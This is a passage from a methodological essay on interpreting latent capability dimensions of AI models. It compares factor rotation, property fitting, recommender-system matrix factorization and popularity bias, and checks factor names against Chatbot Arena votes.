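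Some angle always puts all of the relationship with usage on one dimension and leaves the second with a correlation of zero. Here that angle is 26.6 degrees, and although it gives the tidiest version, the tidiness is not evidence that its axes are the right ones. The analyst also can't use usage data to validate an axis that was lined up with usage, because lining it up guarantees the correlation. In a model with eight dimensions, lining one of them up with usage fixes only 7 of the 28 angles.

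Rotating the factors does not change $R^2$. If $R^2$ is close to zero, no dimension in that space has a linear relationship with usage. If it is 0.45, the factor scores together predict usage, which establishes the first of the three claims an analyst might make (prediction) for the set of dimensions as a whole.

The arrow's direction takes more care to interpret because total usage combines buyers who want different things. If half the buyers choose on coding and half on long documents, the arrow points somewhere between the two, toward a blend that none of them wants. Price and other omitted variables can also change the direction, and a small sample of models leaves it uncertain.

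### Property fitting and PREFMAP

Psychologists and market researchers have long made unlabeled maps of this kind with *multidimensional scaling* (MDS), which uses data on how similar items are, such as car makes or social groups, to place similar ones close together. The data determine the distances between items but not the map's orientation, so researchers who compare two maps rotate one to match the other as closely as possible. Borg (2018) writes in *Typical Mistakes in MDS* that differences which disappear in this step "cannot possibly be meaningful", because the data did not cause them.

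To interpret such a map, researchers use *property fitting*, often called PROFIT. They collect outside ratings of the items and regress each rating on the map coordinates. The regression coefficients are the coordinates of an arrow for that property, as Zaborski explains in *Analiza PROFIT i jej wykorzystanie w badaniu preferencji*, which applies the method to car makes. A worked example from the University of Nebraska-Lincoln uses a three-dimensional map of textures and average ratings of how smooth, hard, slippery, flat and warm each one is. Each rating gets its own regression, which gives five arrows. Regressing usage share on factor scores is the same procedure, but it produces only one arrow.

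PREFMAP, a program that J. Douglas Carroll and Jih-Jie Chang introduced in 1967, does this with preferences. The researcher fixes the map in advance, and the program places each person on it. In the simplest version, each person is represented by an arrow, and the order of the products along it gives that person's ranking. In *A New Stochastic Multidimensional Unfolding Model*, DeSarbo and colleagues draw a map of five products with two consumers. One ranks the products B, E, A, D, C and the other ranks them A, B, C, D, E. Both rankings come from the same map, and there is no special reason to treat either consumer's arrow as an axis.

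PREFMAP can also give each person an ideal point, with preference falling as products get further from it. Cooper and Nakanishi (1983) compare arrows and ideal points using judgments about salt and sugar in the brine of canned green beans, where more is presumably not always better. Usage of AI models could also follow this pattern. If most buyers want a model that is good enough and no better, usage peaks in the middle of a dimension, and an ordinary correlation between the two might be near zero even though the dimension matters a lot to buyers. The bean researchers knew that their axes were salt and sugar before anybody stated a preference, whereas the meaning of benchmark dimensions isn't known in advance.

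*Multidimensional Scaling* (Carroll and Arabie, 1980) describes the regression as mapping the outside variable into a space that is already fixed. A good fit for smoothness means that smoothness increases in a certain direction across the map, but it doesn't show that the horizontal axis *is* smoothness. TIBCO's software manual, *Multidimensional Scaling Introductory Overview*, goes further and recommends the same regressions as a way of interpreting dimensions, although it also warns that the orientation of the axes is arbitrary.

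Bibal, Marion and colleagues (2021), in *BIOT*, criticize property fitting for handling outside features one at a time. They also point out that all rotations of a map are equivalent as maps but lead to different explanations. Their method reverses the regression and chooses the rotation at the same time:

$$XR = FW + E$$

Here $X$ holds the map coordinates, $R$ rotates them, $F$ holds the outside features, $W$ their weights and $E$ the error. The method searches for a rotation in which a few features explain each axis well, so most weights are zero. For AI models, the features might include size, release date, price and usage share in each kind of work. This design is more promising than a regression on total usage, but it needs a lot of outside data. The four datasets that Bibal and colleagues use have between 13 and 31 outside features each. Preferring few features per axis is also still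 the analyst's choice.

In one case, the data alone fix the axes. In the INDSCAL model, everyone shares one map, but each person stretches or shrinks it along the axes because people differ in how much they care about each dimension. If the analyst rotates the axes, stretching along them no longer reproduces the differences between people. Carroll and Arabie report that the dimensions are therefore unique, apart from their order and signs. A similar analysis of AI models would need several datasets on the same models, such as similarity judgments from different groups of users, and those datasets would have to differ by this sort of stretching. The analyst would still have to work out what each dimension means.

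### Several criteria, and predictions of no correlation

A check against usage is a real test when the analyst makes more predictions than there are angles to adjust. Suppose the correlations of 0.6 and 0.3 are for a model's share of programming tokens, and its share of translation tokens correlates at 0.2 with the first dimension and 0.6 with the second. The analyst wants to label the dimensions "coding" and "translation", and predicts that the coding dimension will be uncorrelated with the translation share and the translation dimension will be uncorrelated with the programming share.

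A rotation of 26.6 degrees makes the first half of the prediction true, since programming share then correlates at 0 with the translation dimension. But translation share then correlates at 0.45 with both dimensions. No rotation can make both halves true, because that would require the arrows for the two kinds of usage to be at right angles, and they are 45 degrees apart. Rotation cannot change the angle between the arrows, so this failure is informative in a way that the single correlation was not.

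The analyst could still keep the labels by letting the dimensions correlate. The labels would then be consistent with the numbers only if coding and translation ability correlate at −0.71, which means that models good at one are usually bad at the other. The analyst could check this against other evidence, but it seems unlikely because benchmark scores mostly rise together.

Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, turned this sort of reasoning into a procedure. They treat every test as a combination of a trait and a method of measuring it, so a high correlation between two tests may come from a shared trait or a shared method. To separate the two, a researcher measures at least two traits, each by the same two or more methods. Measures of the same trait by different methods should correlate clearly, and more strongly than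 measures of different traits by different methods. Ideally, they should also correlate more strongly than measures of different traits by the same method.

One of their examples shows how a single method can mislead. In a 1934 study of schoolchildren, classmates' ratings of courtesy and honesty correlated at 0.74, but the honesty ratings correlated at only 0.12 with a word-association test of honesty. Someone who saw only the ratings might have concluded that courtesy and honesty go together, when the ratings may mostly have reflected whether classmates liked the child.

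A measure can also fail because it correlates too well with measures of other traits. Campbell and Fiske rearranged data from a 1936 study of a social intelligence test. Three of its subtests correlated with each other at 0.23 to 0.31, and with subtests of general mental alertness at 0.29 to 0.48. The data were no evidence that social intelligence was a separate ability.

For AI models, the traits could be coding and translation, and the two methods could be benchmarks and usage shares. These methods are not fully independent, since some buyers read benchmark tables before choosing a model. Campbell and Fiske expected this kind of overlap. It raises all the correlations between the two methods, but a researcher can still check whether the correlations for matching traits are higher than the rest. They thought this relative evidence might be all one can hope for in practice.

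Noise complicates the comparison too, because an unreliable measure correlates weakly with everything. *Throwing Out the Bathwater but Keeping the Baby* (Marsh and colleagues, 2026) keeps the logic of the original guidelines but applies it to correlations between latent variables, each estimated from several indicators. This approach suits factor scores well, but usage would also need several indicators, such as tokens, requests and revenue.

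The analyst must also know what the criteria mean independently of the factor model. Total token share doesn't meet this requirement because it mixes many kinds of work. The share of programming tokens is better, though price also affects it.

According to Campbell and Fiske, agreement between two clearly different methods is enough to show convergence, but nobody can ever show that a trait is distinct from *all* others. If a coding dimension passes the test against translation, that rules out translation, but the dimension might still measure how well models follow instructions, or model size. Size is a serious rival because Kearns found that the dominant factor in such data is largely a proxy for it.

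### Can the meaning belong to the whole space?

One could reply that nobody needs to name the axes. If the dimensions together predict something useful, the space may be meaningful as a whole.

Bergner and colleagues argue along these lines about a large online course. They fitted a 20-dimensional model to about 30,000 students' answers to homework and exam questions. Interpreting a table with 20 columns and hundreds of rows would have been very laborious, so they checked the model against popularity, an idea from recommender systems. The midterm exam was open-book, and the course's logs recorded which pages students opened while taking it. Of the 102 homework questions available by then, 17 were especially popular. Separately, the researchers used the factor model to find homework questions that loaded on the same factors as the midterm. They found 12, and 11 of those were among the popular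 17.

That result is impressive, since picking at random would have given about two. The popularity data also left out whether anyone answered correctly, so the match does not come from using the same information twice. Bergner and colleagues conclude that the model is useful but leave the factors unnamed, and recommending homework does not require naming them.

However, their procedure depends on the choice of axes more than the argument suggests. They counted a question as belonging to a factor if its loading was above 1.3, and kept the eight factors with the most midterm questions. Rotating the 20 dimensions would not change any predicted answer, but it would move some loadings above 1.3 and others below it. They acknowledge that the cutoffs are arbitrary and that they did not test other values. Comparing whole sets of loadings would be safer, for example by measuring the angle between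 a homework question and a midterm question in the 20-dimensional space, because rotation does not change these angles.

The same approach works for AI models. An analyst can ask which benchmarks the usage arrow points toward rather than which dimension predicts usage. In the invented table, token share correlates at 0.99 with the long-document test, 0.88 with coding, 0.71 with science and 0.32 with math. These correlations are the same whichever axes the analyst uses. "Buyers choose the models that do well on long documents and coding" is a claim about the whole space, so it doesn't require labels for the dimensions.

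Researchers can also compare studies without labelling the dimensions. Borg describes maps of 13 work values, such as income and job security, for East and West Germans after reunification. After the maps were rotated to match as closely as possible, their coordinates correlated at 0.91, whereas 99% of random maps stayed below 0.62. Both maps showed the same three regions, for needs relating to existence, relationships and growth. Rotation matters for judging whether "Claudiness" and "domain lean" are the same thing, because two studies could find the same plane but place their axes 60 degrees apart. Their second dimensions would then correlate at only 0.5. Researchers should therefore match the two planes before comparing individual dimensions.

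So the reply succeeds for prediction and for describing the direction of usage in the factor space, but it doesn't help someone who wants to use one dimension by name. Maimon and colleagues correctly stress that their labels don't affect the factors or any model's scores. But a customer who picks a model for its high score on "Grad-level reasoning" is relying on one particular axis, and the good fit of the eight-dimensional space doesn't show that this axis is the right one.

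Describing a direction by its nearest benchmarks also assumes that the benchmarks measure what their names suggest. Ai2 found that BBQ scores mostly follow general reasoning, so an analyst who saw usage pointing toward BBQ might wrongly conclude that buyers want models free of social stereotypes.

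## Popularity and latent factors in recommender systems

Bergner and colleagues describe their check against popularity as an analogy to recommender systems, but recommender researchers rarely run such checks. For much recommender data, the check would also be nearly circular, because the factors and the popularity counts come from the same table.

### Predicting ratings with matrix factorization

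A film service's data form a table with users as rows, films as columns and ratings as entries. *Matrix factorization* fills in the empty cells by describing each user and each film with a short list of numbers. *Matrix Factorization Techniques for Recommender Systems* (Koren, Bell and Volinsky, 2009) explains the version that put their team in the lead in the Netflix Prize, a contest to improve the company's film recommendations. Netflix had released more than 100 million ratings, from one to five stars, by about 500,000 customers on more than 17,000 films, but these filled only about 1% of the table.

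Their model predicts user $u$'s rating of film $i$ as

$$\hat r_{ui} = \mu + b_i + b_u + q_i^{T}p_u$$

Here $\mu$ is the average of all ratings. The *bias terms* $b_i$ and $b_u$ measure how far above or below that average the film's ratings and the user's ratings tend to be. In the paper's example, the average is 3.7 stars, *Titanic* is rated 0.5 above average, and a critical user named Joe rates films 0.3 below average. Before accounting for Joe's particular tastes, the model predicts that he will give *Titanic* 3.7 + 0.5 − 0.3 = 3.9 stars.

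The last term accounts for the user's taste. The vector $q_i$ lists how much of each factor the film has, and $p_u$ lists how much the user likes each factor. Suppose there are two factors, and *Titanic*'s values are 0.8 and −0.5, while Joe's are 0.5 and 0.4. Multiplying the two values for each factor and adding the products gives 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2, which raises the prediction to 4.1 stars.

To find all these numbers, the computer minimizes the squared error on the known ratings plus a penalty:

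$$\sum_{\text{known}} (r_{ui}-\hat r_{ui})^2 + \lambda\left(\|q_i\|^2+\|p_u\|^2+b_i^2+b_u^2\right)$$

The penalty keeps the numbers small, which keeps the model from fitting elaborate tastes to somebody who has rated three films. One way to find the numbers is to hold the films' numbers fixed while calculating the best ones for the users, then swap, and repeat until the error stops falling.

The test is how well the model predicts ratings that were withheld from it. Contestants submitted predictions for about 3 million withheld ratings, and Netflix computed the root-mean-square error. Netflix's own system had an error of 0.9514, and the $1 million prize required 0.8563. Koren and colleagues found that accuracy kept improving as they added factors, and their largest model had 1,500 factors. Zeng and Papailiopoulos also tested their benchmark model on withheld scores, but in their much smaller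 matrix, two dimensions worked best.

### How researchers interpret the factors

Researchers usually interpret a factor by looking at the films at its two ends. Koren and colleagues did this with the Netflix data. Their first factor has lowbrow comedies and horror films at one end (*Half Baked*, *Freddy vs. Jason*) and serious films with strong female leads at the other (*Sophie's Choice*, *Moonstruck*). The second runs from quirky independent films to mainstream, formulaic ones. *Annie Hall* and *Citizen Kane* are close together on these two factors. They differ greatly in style but are both regarded as classics, and the third factor separates them. Koren and colleagues warn that some factors may be "completely uninterpretable".

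A more recent example is *Latent Geometry of Taste* (2026), which maps selected films and takes the clustering of similar genres as confirmation that the factors are meaningful. Rotating the axes leaves these clusters intact, so they support the space as a whole but provide little evidence about any single factor.

Another approach uses information from outside the ratings. In *Latent Factor Interpretations for Collaborative Filtering*, Datta, Kovaleva and colleagues (2017) fitted a factor model to 20 million ratings from MovieLens, a film recommendation site run by researchers. They then trained a second set of models to predict each film's factor values from its genre, director, keywords and plot devices. Replacing the original values with these predictions gives what they call a shadow model, which makes similar recommendations from features that people understand. It might show that a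 user was recommended a *Star Trek* film because of its genre and keywords about action in space.

To check this, they simulated users with known preferences and scored from 0 to 1 how well the method recovered them. In one setting the score was 0.75, compared with 0.51 for preferences they had partly randomized. In another it was 0.22 compared with 0.19, a difference that could easily be chance. The method also explains predicted ratings, which depend on all the factors together, so it doesn't name any individual factor.

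Most recommender researchers don't try to name the factors. *Recommender Systems* (2023), an introduction to the field, notes that factors need not match any property of films or users that a person would recognize. The statistician Cosma Shalizi remarks in his notebook page *Recommender Systems and Collaborative Filtering* (2019) that factor models play a large role in the field, yet people seem uninterested in interpreting the factors. This makes sense for a company that only wants to recommend films.

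Recommender research therefore offers AI researchers no established practice of interpreting factors by comparing them with popularity. Bergner and colleagues come closest, and they present their check as novel. Recommender researchers usually validate models by measuring accuracy on withheld data. *We're Still Doing It (All) Wrong* (Said, Pera and Ekstrand, 2025) criticizes even this, because a model can predict past clicks without helping people find anything better. It cites a review in which 32% of evaluation-focused papers used a single measure.

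Popularity comes up often in this research, mostly as a nuisance. For example, *Discovering Topics from Linear Autoencoders* (2026) gives each item a separate weight for its popularity so that popular items don't dominate the factors.

### Popularity is already in the matrix

Many services have no ratings and record only what people watched, clicked or bought, which researchers call *implicit feedback*. Hu, Koren and Volinsky point out in *Collaborative Filtering for Implicit Feedback Datasets* that such data contain little evidence of what people dislike. The table has a 1 where a user chose an item and a 0 everywhere else, and a 0 may only mean that the user had never heard of the item. An item's popularity is then the sum of its column.

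| | Film 1 | Film 2 | Film 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| User 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| User 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| User 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| User 4 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Popularity | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Leading singular vector | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.19 |

The last row comes from the *singular value decomposition*, which breaks a matrix into patterns and orders them by size, called their singular values. The leading singular vector lists the films' values on the largest pattern. Without bias terms, this pattern is the first dimension that matrix factorization finds. The cosine similarity between popularity and the leading singular vector is about 0.997, where 1 means the two lists' entries are in the same proportions and 0 means the lists are at right angles.

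The leading singular vector is close to the popularity counts because it is a weighted popularity count. Suppose users 1 and 2 each count as 1.59 people, user 3 as 1 and user 4 as 1.23. The column totals are then 5.40, 3.18 and 1.23, in the same proportions as the leading singular vector. Ordinary popularity counts every user equally, while the decomposition gives more weight to users who chose more films or more popular ones. If an analyst labels the first dimension "mainstream appeal", its match with popularity is not independent evidence for that label, because both are totals of the same columns.

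Lin, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Recommendation Models Amplify Popularity Bias?*, found the same thing in real data. They trained three recommendation models on each of three datasets and decomposed the predicted scores. The cosine between popularity and the leading singular vector was above 0.98 throughout. They also proved a theorem with two conditions:

- Popularity follows a power law, so that the item in place $g$ has popularity proportional to $g^{-\alpha}$.
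- The model has enough capacity to fit the data.

Let $r$ be the list of popularity counts, $r_{\max}$ the largest of them, $q_1$ the leading singular vector, $\sigma_1$ its singular value, $s$ the ratio of $\sigma_1^2$ to $r_{\max}$, and $\zeta(\alpha)$ the sum $1 + 1/2^\alpha + 1/3^\alpha + \dots$ Then

$$\cos(r,q_1)\ \ge\ \sqrt{\frac{s\,(s+1-\zeta(\alpha))}{\zeta(2\alpha)}}$$

and for $\alpha > 2$ there is a simpler guarantee:

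$$\cos(r,q_1)\ \ge\ \sqrt{\frac{2-\zeta(\alpha)}{\zeta(2\alpha)}}$$

The second, simpler bound is 0.89 when $\alpha$ is 3 and 0.96 when it is 4, and it approaches 1 as popularity becomes more concentrated in a few items. But real data can be much less concentrated. If $\alpha$ were 2 in MovieLens, all the films together would have at most 1.64 times as many interactions as the top film. The square of a singular value cannot exceed the total number of interactions, so $\sigma_1^2$ would be at most 1.64 times $r_{\max}$, but Lin and colleagues report that it is about 120 times $r_{\max}$. The simpler bound therefore can't apply to MovieLens, and the measured cosines are better evidence than the theorem.

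Lyubinin (2025), in *Popularity Bias Alignment Estimates*, drops the power law and allows any distribution of popularity. The direct generalization guarantees a cosine of only 0.79 for the small table above. (This uses a square root that appears in the proof but is missing from the printed theorem.) Another of Lyubinin's bounds does much better. Let $\mu$ be the sum of the squared popularity counts divided by the number of users, and $\sigma_2$ the second singular value. If $\mu$ is larger than $\sigma_2^2$, then

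$$\cos^2(r,q_1)\ \ge\ \frac{\sigma_1^2(\mu-\sigma_2^2)}{\mu(\sigma_1^2-\sigma_2^2)}$$

In the small table, $\mu$ is 21/4 = 5.25, and the squares of the first two singular values are 5.40 and 1.32. The bound guarantees a cosine of at least 0.995, and the true value is 0.997.

Lyubinin's results also show when popularity matches the leading singular vector less closely. If three users choose only films 1 and 2, and two others choose only films 3 and 4, the films' popularity counts are 3, 3, 2 and 2. The leading singular vector reflects only the larger audience, with zeros for films 3 and 4, so its cosine with popularity drops to 0.83. The second singular vector reflects the other audience, and a weighted sum of the two vectors reproduces popularity exactly. So popularity may spread over several dimensions when a service has separate audiences of similar size.

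If the first dimension is mostly popularity, removing it should do little harm to personal recommendations. *Matrix Factorization Equals Efficient Co-occurrence Representation* (2018) reports a test of this on MovieLens that ignored the star values. Removing the first dimension left accuracy almost the same but noticeably changed the number of different films recommended across all users.

Popularity can also affect how similar items appear. *Do Similarity Measures Measure Similarity?* (2026) examines how strongly pairs of items are associated in several datasets and finds that popularity alone accounts for between 88% and essentially all of the variation across popularity levels. This is a reason to be careful about naming a factor after the items that cluster on it, although these figures are averages over many pairs and don't show that similarity of taste is an illusion.

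The circularity is less severe with star ratings. Popularity is then the number of people who rated a film, while the factors come from how many stars they gave it, with bias terms accounting for the film's average rating. Popularity and the factors are still only partly separate, because people mostly rate films they expected to like.

For a score matrix, the equivalent circular check is to compare the general dimension with each model's average benchmark score. In the invented table of models A to D, the averages are 68.25, 61, 41.5 and 34.25, and their correlation with the general dimension is 0.998. The correlation would be just as high if the benchmarks measured memorization of test questions. Usage share avoids this problem because it isn't the sum of any row or column in the score matrix.

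### How exposure creates popularity

People can only choose what they come across, and they are more likely to try things that others have chosen. Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006), in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, measured this effect with a website called Music Lab. Visitors saw a menu of 48 songs by unknown bands. They could listen to a song, rate it, and then download it.

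The researchers randomly assigned 20% of the visitors to an independent group, who saw only the names of bands and songs. They assigned another 10% to each of eight "worlds", where visitors could also see how often earlier visitors to the same world had downloaded each song. Every song started with zero downloads in every world, so the researchers could watch the same market develop eight times.

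They ran the experiment twice, with 7,149 participants the first time and 7,192 the second. In the first run, the songs appeared in a grid in random order, and the eight worlds also showed download counts beside them. In the second, the eight worlds showed the songs in a single list, with the most downloaded at the top.

In both runs, downloads were more unequal in all eight worlds than in the independent group. A song's share of the downloads also differed more between worlds than between random halves of the independent group. Both effects were larger with the ranked list. Salganik and colleagues measured a song's quality by its share of downloads in the independent group. Better songs did better on average. The best rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible.

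In a follow-up, *Leading the Herd Astray*, Salganik and Watts inverted the songs' true popularity and showed the false figures to 12,207 new participants. Most songs' false popularity became real over time, but the inversion did not persist across the market as a whole.

Popularity may still be a useful criterion despite these results. In the first Music Lab run, a song's average star rating correlated at 0.87 with the chance that a listener would download it, so downloads reflected what people liked once they had listened. The distortion came from which songs they chose to listen to. An AI marketplace that publishes a usage ranking gives its customers much the same information as the ranked list of songs gave listeners. The effect may be weaker there, because a business can test several models on its own work and loses money if it picks badly, but we can't tell from Music Lab how much weaker.

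A recommender system adds another feedback loop, because it learns from choices that its own recommendations influenced. *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility* (Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt, 2017) simulated this loop in communities of 100 users with fixed preferences, adding ten new items at every step. Users chose items based on what they knew of their own preferences and each item's place in the recommended list. An item in tenth place needed more than six times the appeal of the item in first place to be chosen over it.

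The researchers compared six ways of recommending items, including matrix factorization, a plain popularity list, random order, and an ideal system that knew everyone's true preferences. After ten steps with only new items, each system retrained on the accumulated choices at each of the next 90 steps. All the systems except random order made users' choices more alike than the ideal system did, and users did not benefit from the extra similarity. The users who got the least value tended to be those whose choices had become most similar to their nearest neighbor's.

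The simulation's most important result for popularity as a criterion is that matrix factorization concentrated users' choices on fewer items than a system based on item descriptions did, even though the two systems made users about equally alike. Preferences followed the same rules under both systems, so the popularity counts partly reflected which algorithm the platform was running. The simulation used simple assumptions and doesn't show how large the effect would be on a real platform.

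Lin and colleagues report that on Douban, a Chinese review site, the most popular 20% of items account for 86.3% of interactions. A matrix factorization model trained on those interactions filled more than 99.7% of its recommendation slots with those items. If users follow such recommendations, the next round of data will be even more lopsided.

### Weighting by the probability of exposure

The field's main remedy is to give more weight to observations that were unlikely to appear in the data. In *Recommendations as Treatments*, Schnabel, Swaminathan and colleagues (2016) compare recommending a film to giving a patient a drug. In both cases, researchers see the outcome only for people who got the treatment, and those people are not a random sample.

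Suppose that 500 horror fans would give a film five stars and 500 other users would give it one, so the true average is 3. Each fan has a 50% chance of watching and rating it, and each of the others has a 5% chance. The service can expect 250 five-star ratings and 25 one-star ratings, which average about 4.6. Weighting each rating by one divided by its probability of appearing corrects this bias. Each fan's rating then counts as two and each of the other ratings as twenty, which restores the two groups of 500 and the average of 3.

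The general formula, called *inverse propensity scoring*, is

$$\hat R = \frac{1}{UI}\sum_{\text{observed}}\frac{\delta_{ui}}{P_{ui}}$$

where $U$ and $I$ are the numbers of users and items, $\delta_{ui}$ is the quantity to average, such as a prediction error, and $P_{ui}$ is the probability of observing that entry. An entry appears with probability $P_{ui}$ and counts $1/P_{ui}$ times when it does, so on average it counts exactly once.

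Schnabel and colleagues tested this on a dataset where they knew every rating and revealed about 5%. One set of predictions rated some one-star films as five-star, and its true average error was 0.102 stars. Another rated four-star films as five-star, with a true error of 0.026. Without weighting, the estimated errors were 0.011 and 0.173, which made the worse predictions look better. With weighting, both estimates were correct to three decimal places.

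They could compute the right weights because they had set the probabilities themselves. On a real platform, somebody has to estimate them. *Bias and Debias in Recommender System* (2020), a survey of the field, warns that the method is reliable only if the probabilities are right, and says that checking them in complicated settings is an open problem. Every probability must also be above zero. Said and colleagues point out that if a user never had a chance to see an item, no weighting can show how good a recommendation it would have been. Very small probabilities make the estimate noisy, because a few observations then represent a large group.

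Usage data needs a slightly different correction, one that removes the influence of what the platform showed people but keeps the influence of their own preferences. A horror fan's preference for horror distorts an average rating, but a popularity count should reflect it. Chaney and colleagues note that researchers working with implicit data want to predict people's choices, not correct for them.

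If 80% of customers come across model A and a quarter of those use it, A has 20% of all customers. If 10% come across model B and 60% of those use it, B has 6%. Dividing these shares by exposure gives 25% for A and 60% for B, which reverses the order. This correction assumes that the customers who found B are like those who didn't. If B is a specialist model that only programmers hear about, the 60% is a poor guide to what everyone else would do. An analyst would need to know who saw which models and why, and a table of token totals doesn't contain that. Chaney and colleagues advise platforms to record what their recommendation system did alongside users' choices, which would also help here.

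### Comparing films with AI models

The two settings use the same mathematics on different kinds of data:

| | Film recommender | AI benchmarks and usage |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides which cells have entries | Users choose films | Developers and evaluators choose benchmarks |
| What an entry records | Taste | Success |
| What a row's average reflects | How generous the user is | How capable the model is |
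| Number of rows | About 500,000 customers (Netflix) | 84 models, many of them related (Zeng and Papailiopoulos) |
| What popularity or usage share describes | Columns of the same table | Rows of the score matrix |

An empty cell in a table of film ratings often means that the user expected to dislike the film. In a table of benchmark scores, an empty cell doesn't reflect the model's own inclinations, because AI models don't avoid benchmarks they would fail, but it may reflect the developer's decision to leave out an embarrassing result. Weighting by the probability of observation would help with both tables in principle, but for benchmarks the analyst would have to model developers' reporting decisions.

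Two people can disagree about *Freddy vs. Jason* without either being wrong, whereas a math problem has a correct answer, so the bias terms mean different things in the two settings. Joe's harshness as a critic is irrelevant to which films suit him, so a recommender system subtracts it before looking for factors. The corresponding number for an AI model is its average score, and subtracting that would remove most of the general capability dimension. An analyst who copies the film method without noticing this difference will be left with dimensions of relative strength and may wrongly conclude that there is no general one.

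A correlation between popularity and a film factor can be estimated from thousands of films, but there are far fewer AI models, and many share a developer, a base model or training data. If usage share correlated at 0.3 with the second capability dimension across 84 independent models, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.09 to 0.48. If the 84 models were related and contained only as much information as 20 independent ones, the interval would run from about −0.16 to 0.66, which is compatible with no relationship.

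Film popularity describes the columns of the table that the factors come from. In a score matrix, the columns are benchmarks, so the counterpart of popularity would be the number of models with a score on each benchmark. Nobody has proposed that number as a guide to capability. Usage share describes AI models, which are the rows of the score matrix. AI models take the place of films only in a second table, where the rows are customers and the columns are AI models.

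The analogy works well for filling in missing scores. In both settings, a few broad patterns in the known entries help predict the unknown ones, and we can test the predictions on withheld entries.

Usage share is a better criterion for interpreting a dimension than popularity is in implicit film data. It comes from a different table than the benchmark scores, filled in by different people for different reasons, so the arithmetic alone doesn't force it to correlate with the general dimension. A correlation of 0.7 between token share and a benchmark dimension would be more informative than the 0.98 that Lin and colleagues found for films. It would still need an explanation, since exposure could produce it if customers mostly hear about the models with the best benchmark results.

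The advantage disappears if an analyst factors the usage table itself. A marketplace could build a matrix of customers and AI models, with a 1 wherever a customer used a model, and extract dimensions from it. The first dimension would probably resemble each model's number of customers, for the same reason it does with films. That resemblance would not show that customers had recognized the most capable models.

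## Checks against human preference votes

Popularity depends partly on which AI models people happen to come across. Blind votes largely avoid this problem because voters don't choose which models they judge and don't know the models' names until after they vote. Maimon and colleagues found eight factors in the scores of 60 models on 44 tasks and checked these factors against votes from Chatbot Arena.

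### From blind votes to ratings

A visitor to Chatbot Arena, which later became LMArena and is now called Arena, types a prompt and receives answers from two models. The visitor votes for one answer, declares a tie or says that both are bad, and only then sees which models wrote them. The site turns the votes into ratings with the Bradley–Terry model. The probability that model $i$ beats model $j$ depends only on the gap between their ratings $R$:

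$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{1}{1+10^{(R_j-R_i)/400}}$$

A model with a 100-point lead should win 64% of the votes that pick a winner.

This design removes several influences on usage. The site is free, so price doesn't matter. Voters can't favor a famous developer, and no model is the default. The site shows some models far more often than others. *The Leaderboard Illusion* reports that a single Google or OpenAI model could appear in up to 34% of a day's comparisons, compared with at most 3.3% for the startup Reka. But a rating depends on how often a model wins, not how often it appears, so a rarely shown model can still earn a high rating.

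### How the eight factors got their names

For each factor, Maimon and colleagues selected the tasks with unusually large loadings, gave descriptions of them to two language models, and asked for a name that described a skill. The researchers then edited the suggested names. Rewording the request, even to leave out the word "skill", led to the same interpretations. The procedure is therefore consistent, but the same task descriptions could lead to the same mistake every time.

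Some factor names have much better support than others. Nine tasks load on "General NLU" (natural language understanding) at 0.78 or above. The largest loading on "Social & ethical judgment" is 0.38, for a test of spotting toxic comments, so the factor explains only about 14% of the variance in that test. Most of the factors also divide the tasks by format, with classification tasks on some and text generation on others, so they may partly reflect format.

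The two models with the highest factor scores on "Grad-level reasoning" are Pythia-Chat-7B, a small open model, and Claude 3.5 Haiku, ahead of much larger models. Maimon and colleagues attribute this to training on scientific papers and graduate-level questions. It could also mean that the factor is not graduate-level reasoning.

Thirteen of the 60 models had Chatbot Arena ratings. The table shows how well four different scores reproduce the ranking of those 13.

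| Score | Rank correlation with Arena ratings |
|---|---|
| Average of the eight factor scores | 0.73 |
| Same check with principal components | 0.28 |
| Plain average of task scores | about 0.86 |
| HotpotQA (questions that combine facts from several Wikipedia pages) | about 0.97 |

Maimon and colleagues see the gap between 0.73 and 0.28 as evidence that factor analysis recovers the abilities behind human preferences better than principal component analysis does. But the plain average, which uses no hidden dimensions, matches the votes better than either. HotpotQA matches them better still, but it is the best of 44 tasks. With so few models, the best of 44 tasks unrelated to the votes would correlate with them at about 0.6 by chance.

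### What 13 models can show

The correlation of 0.73 has a 95% confidence interval of about 0.30 to 0.91, and the correlation of 0.28 has one of about −0.32 to 0.72. So the factor average is probably related to the votes, but perhaps only weakly. When Maimon and colleagues removed one model at a time, the correlations averaged 0.72, with a standard deviation of 0.06. This shows that the result doesn't depend on any single model, but a different set of 13 models might still give a different result.

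Both correlations come from the same 13 models and the same votes, so the overlap between their intervals doesn't show whether factor analysis did better. That depends on how strongly the two averages correlate with each other. A standard test for comparing correlations from the same data gives a p-value of about 0.04 for the difference if the averages correlate at 0.6, and about 0.12 if they correlate at 0.3.

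An average of principal components is also hard to interpret, because each component's sign is arbitrary and reversing one changes the average. Eight components have 128 possible averages, counting each average and its negative as one. Rotating the factors would change their average too. Regressing the ratings on all eight factors would avoid both problems, but 13 models are too few for that, because eight factors unrelated to the votes would explain about two-thirds of the variance by chance.

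The same shortage of models affects the results for individual skills. The intervals below are approximate, and the last column summarizes how Maimon and colleagues explain each correlation.

| Factor | Correlation with Arena ratings | 95% interval | Their explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| General NLU | 0.70 | 0.24 to 0.90 | Voters reward it |
| Domain QA | 0.65 | 0.15 to 0.88 | Voters reward it |
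| Long-document comprehension | 0.42 | −0.17 to 0.79 | Depends on the prompt |
| Social & ethical judgment | 0.39 | −0.21 to 0.77 | Depends on the prompt |
| Grad-level reasoning | 0.29 | −0.31 to 0.73 | Voters overlook it |
| Instruction following & generation | 0.25 | −0.35 to 0.70 | Depends on the prompt |
| Precision & fidelity | 0.12 | −0.46 to 0.63 | Voters overlook it |
| Entailment & bias | −0.81 | −0.94 to −0.47 | Voters penalize it |

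Only three of the eight intervals exclude zero. Maimon and colleagues give a p-value of 0.041 for long-document comprehension, but a correlation of 0.42 across 13 models has a two-sided p-value of about 0.15. The data also can't show that voters care more about general language understanding than about graduate-level reasoning. If the true correlations were 0.70 and 0.29, an analyst would need more than 50 models for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

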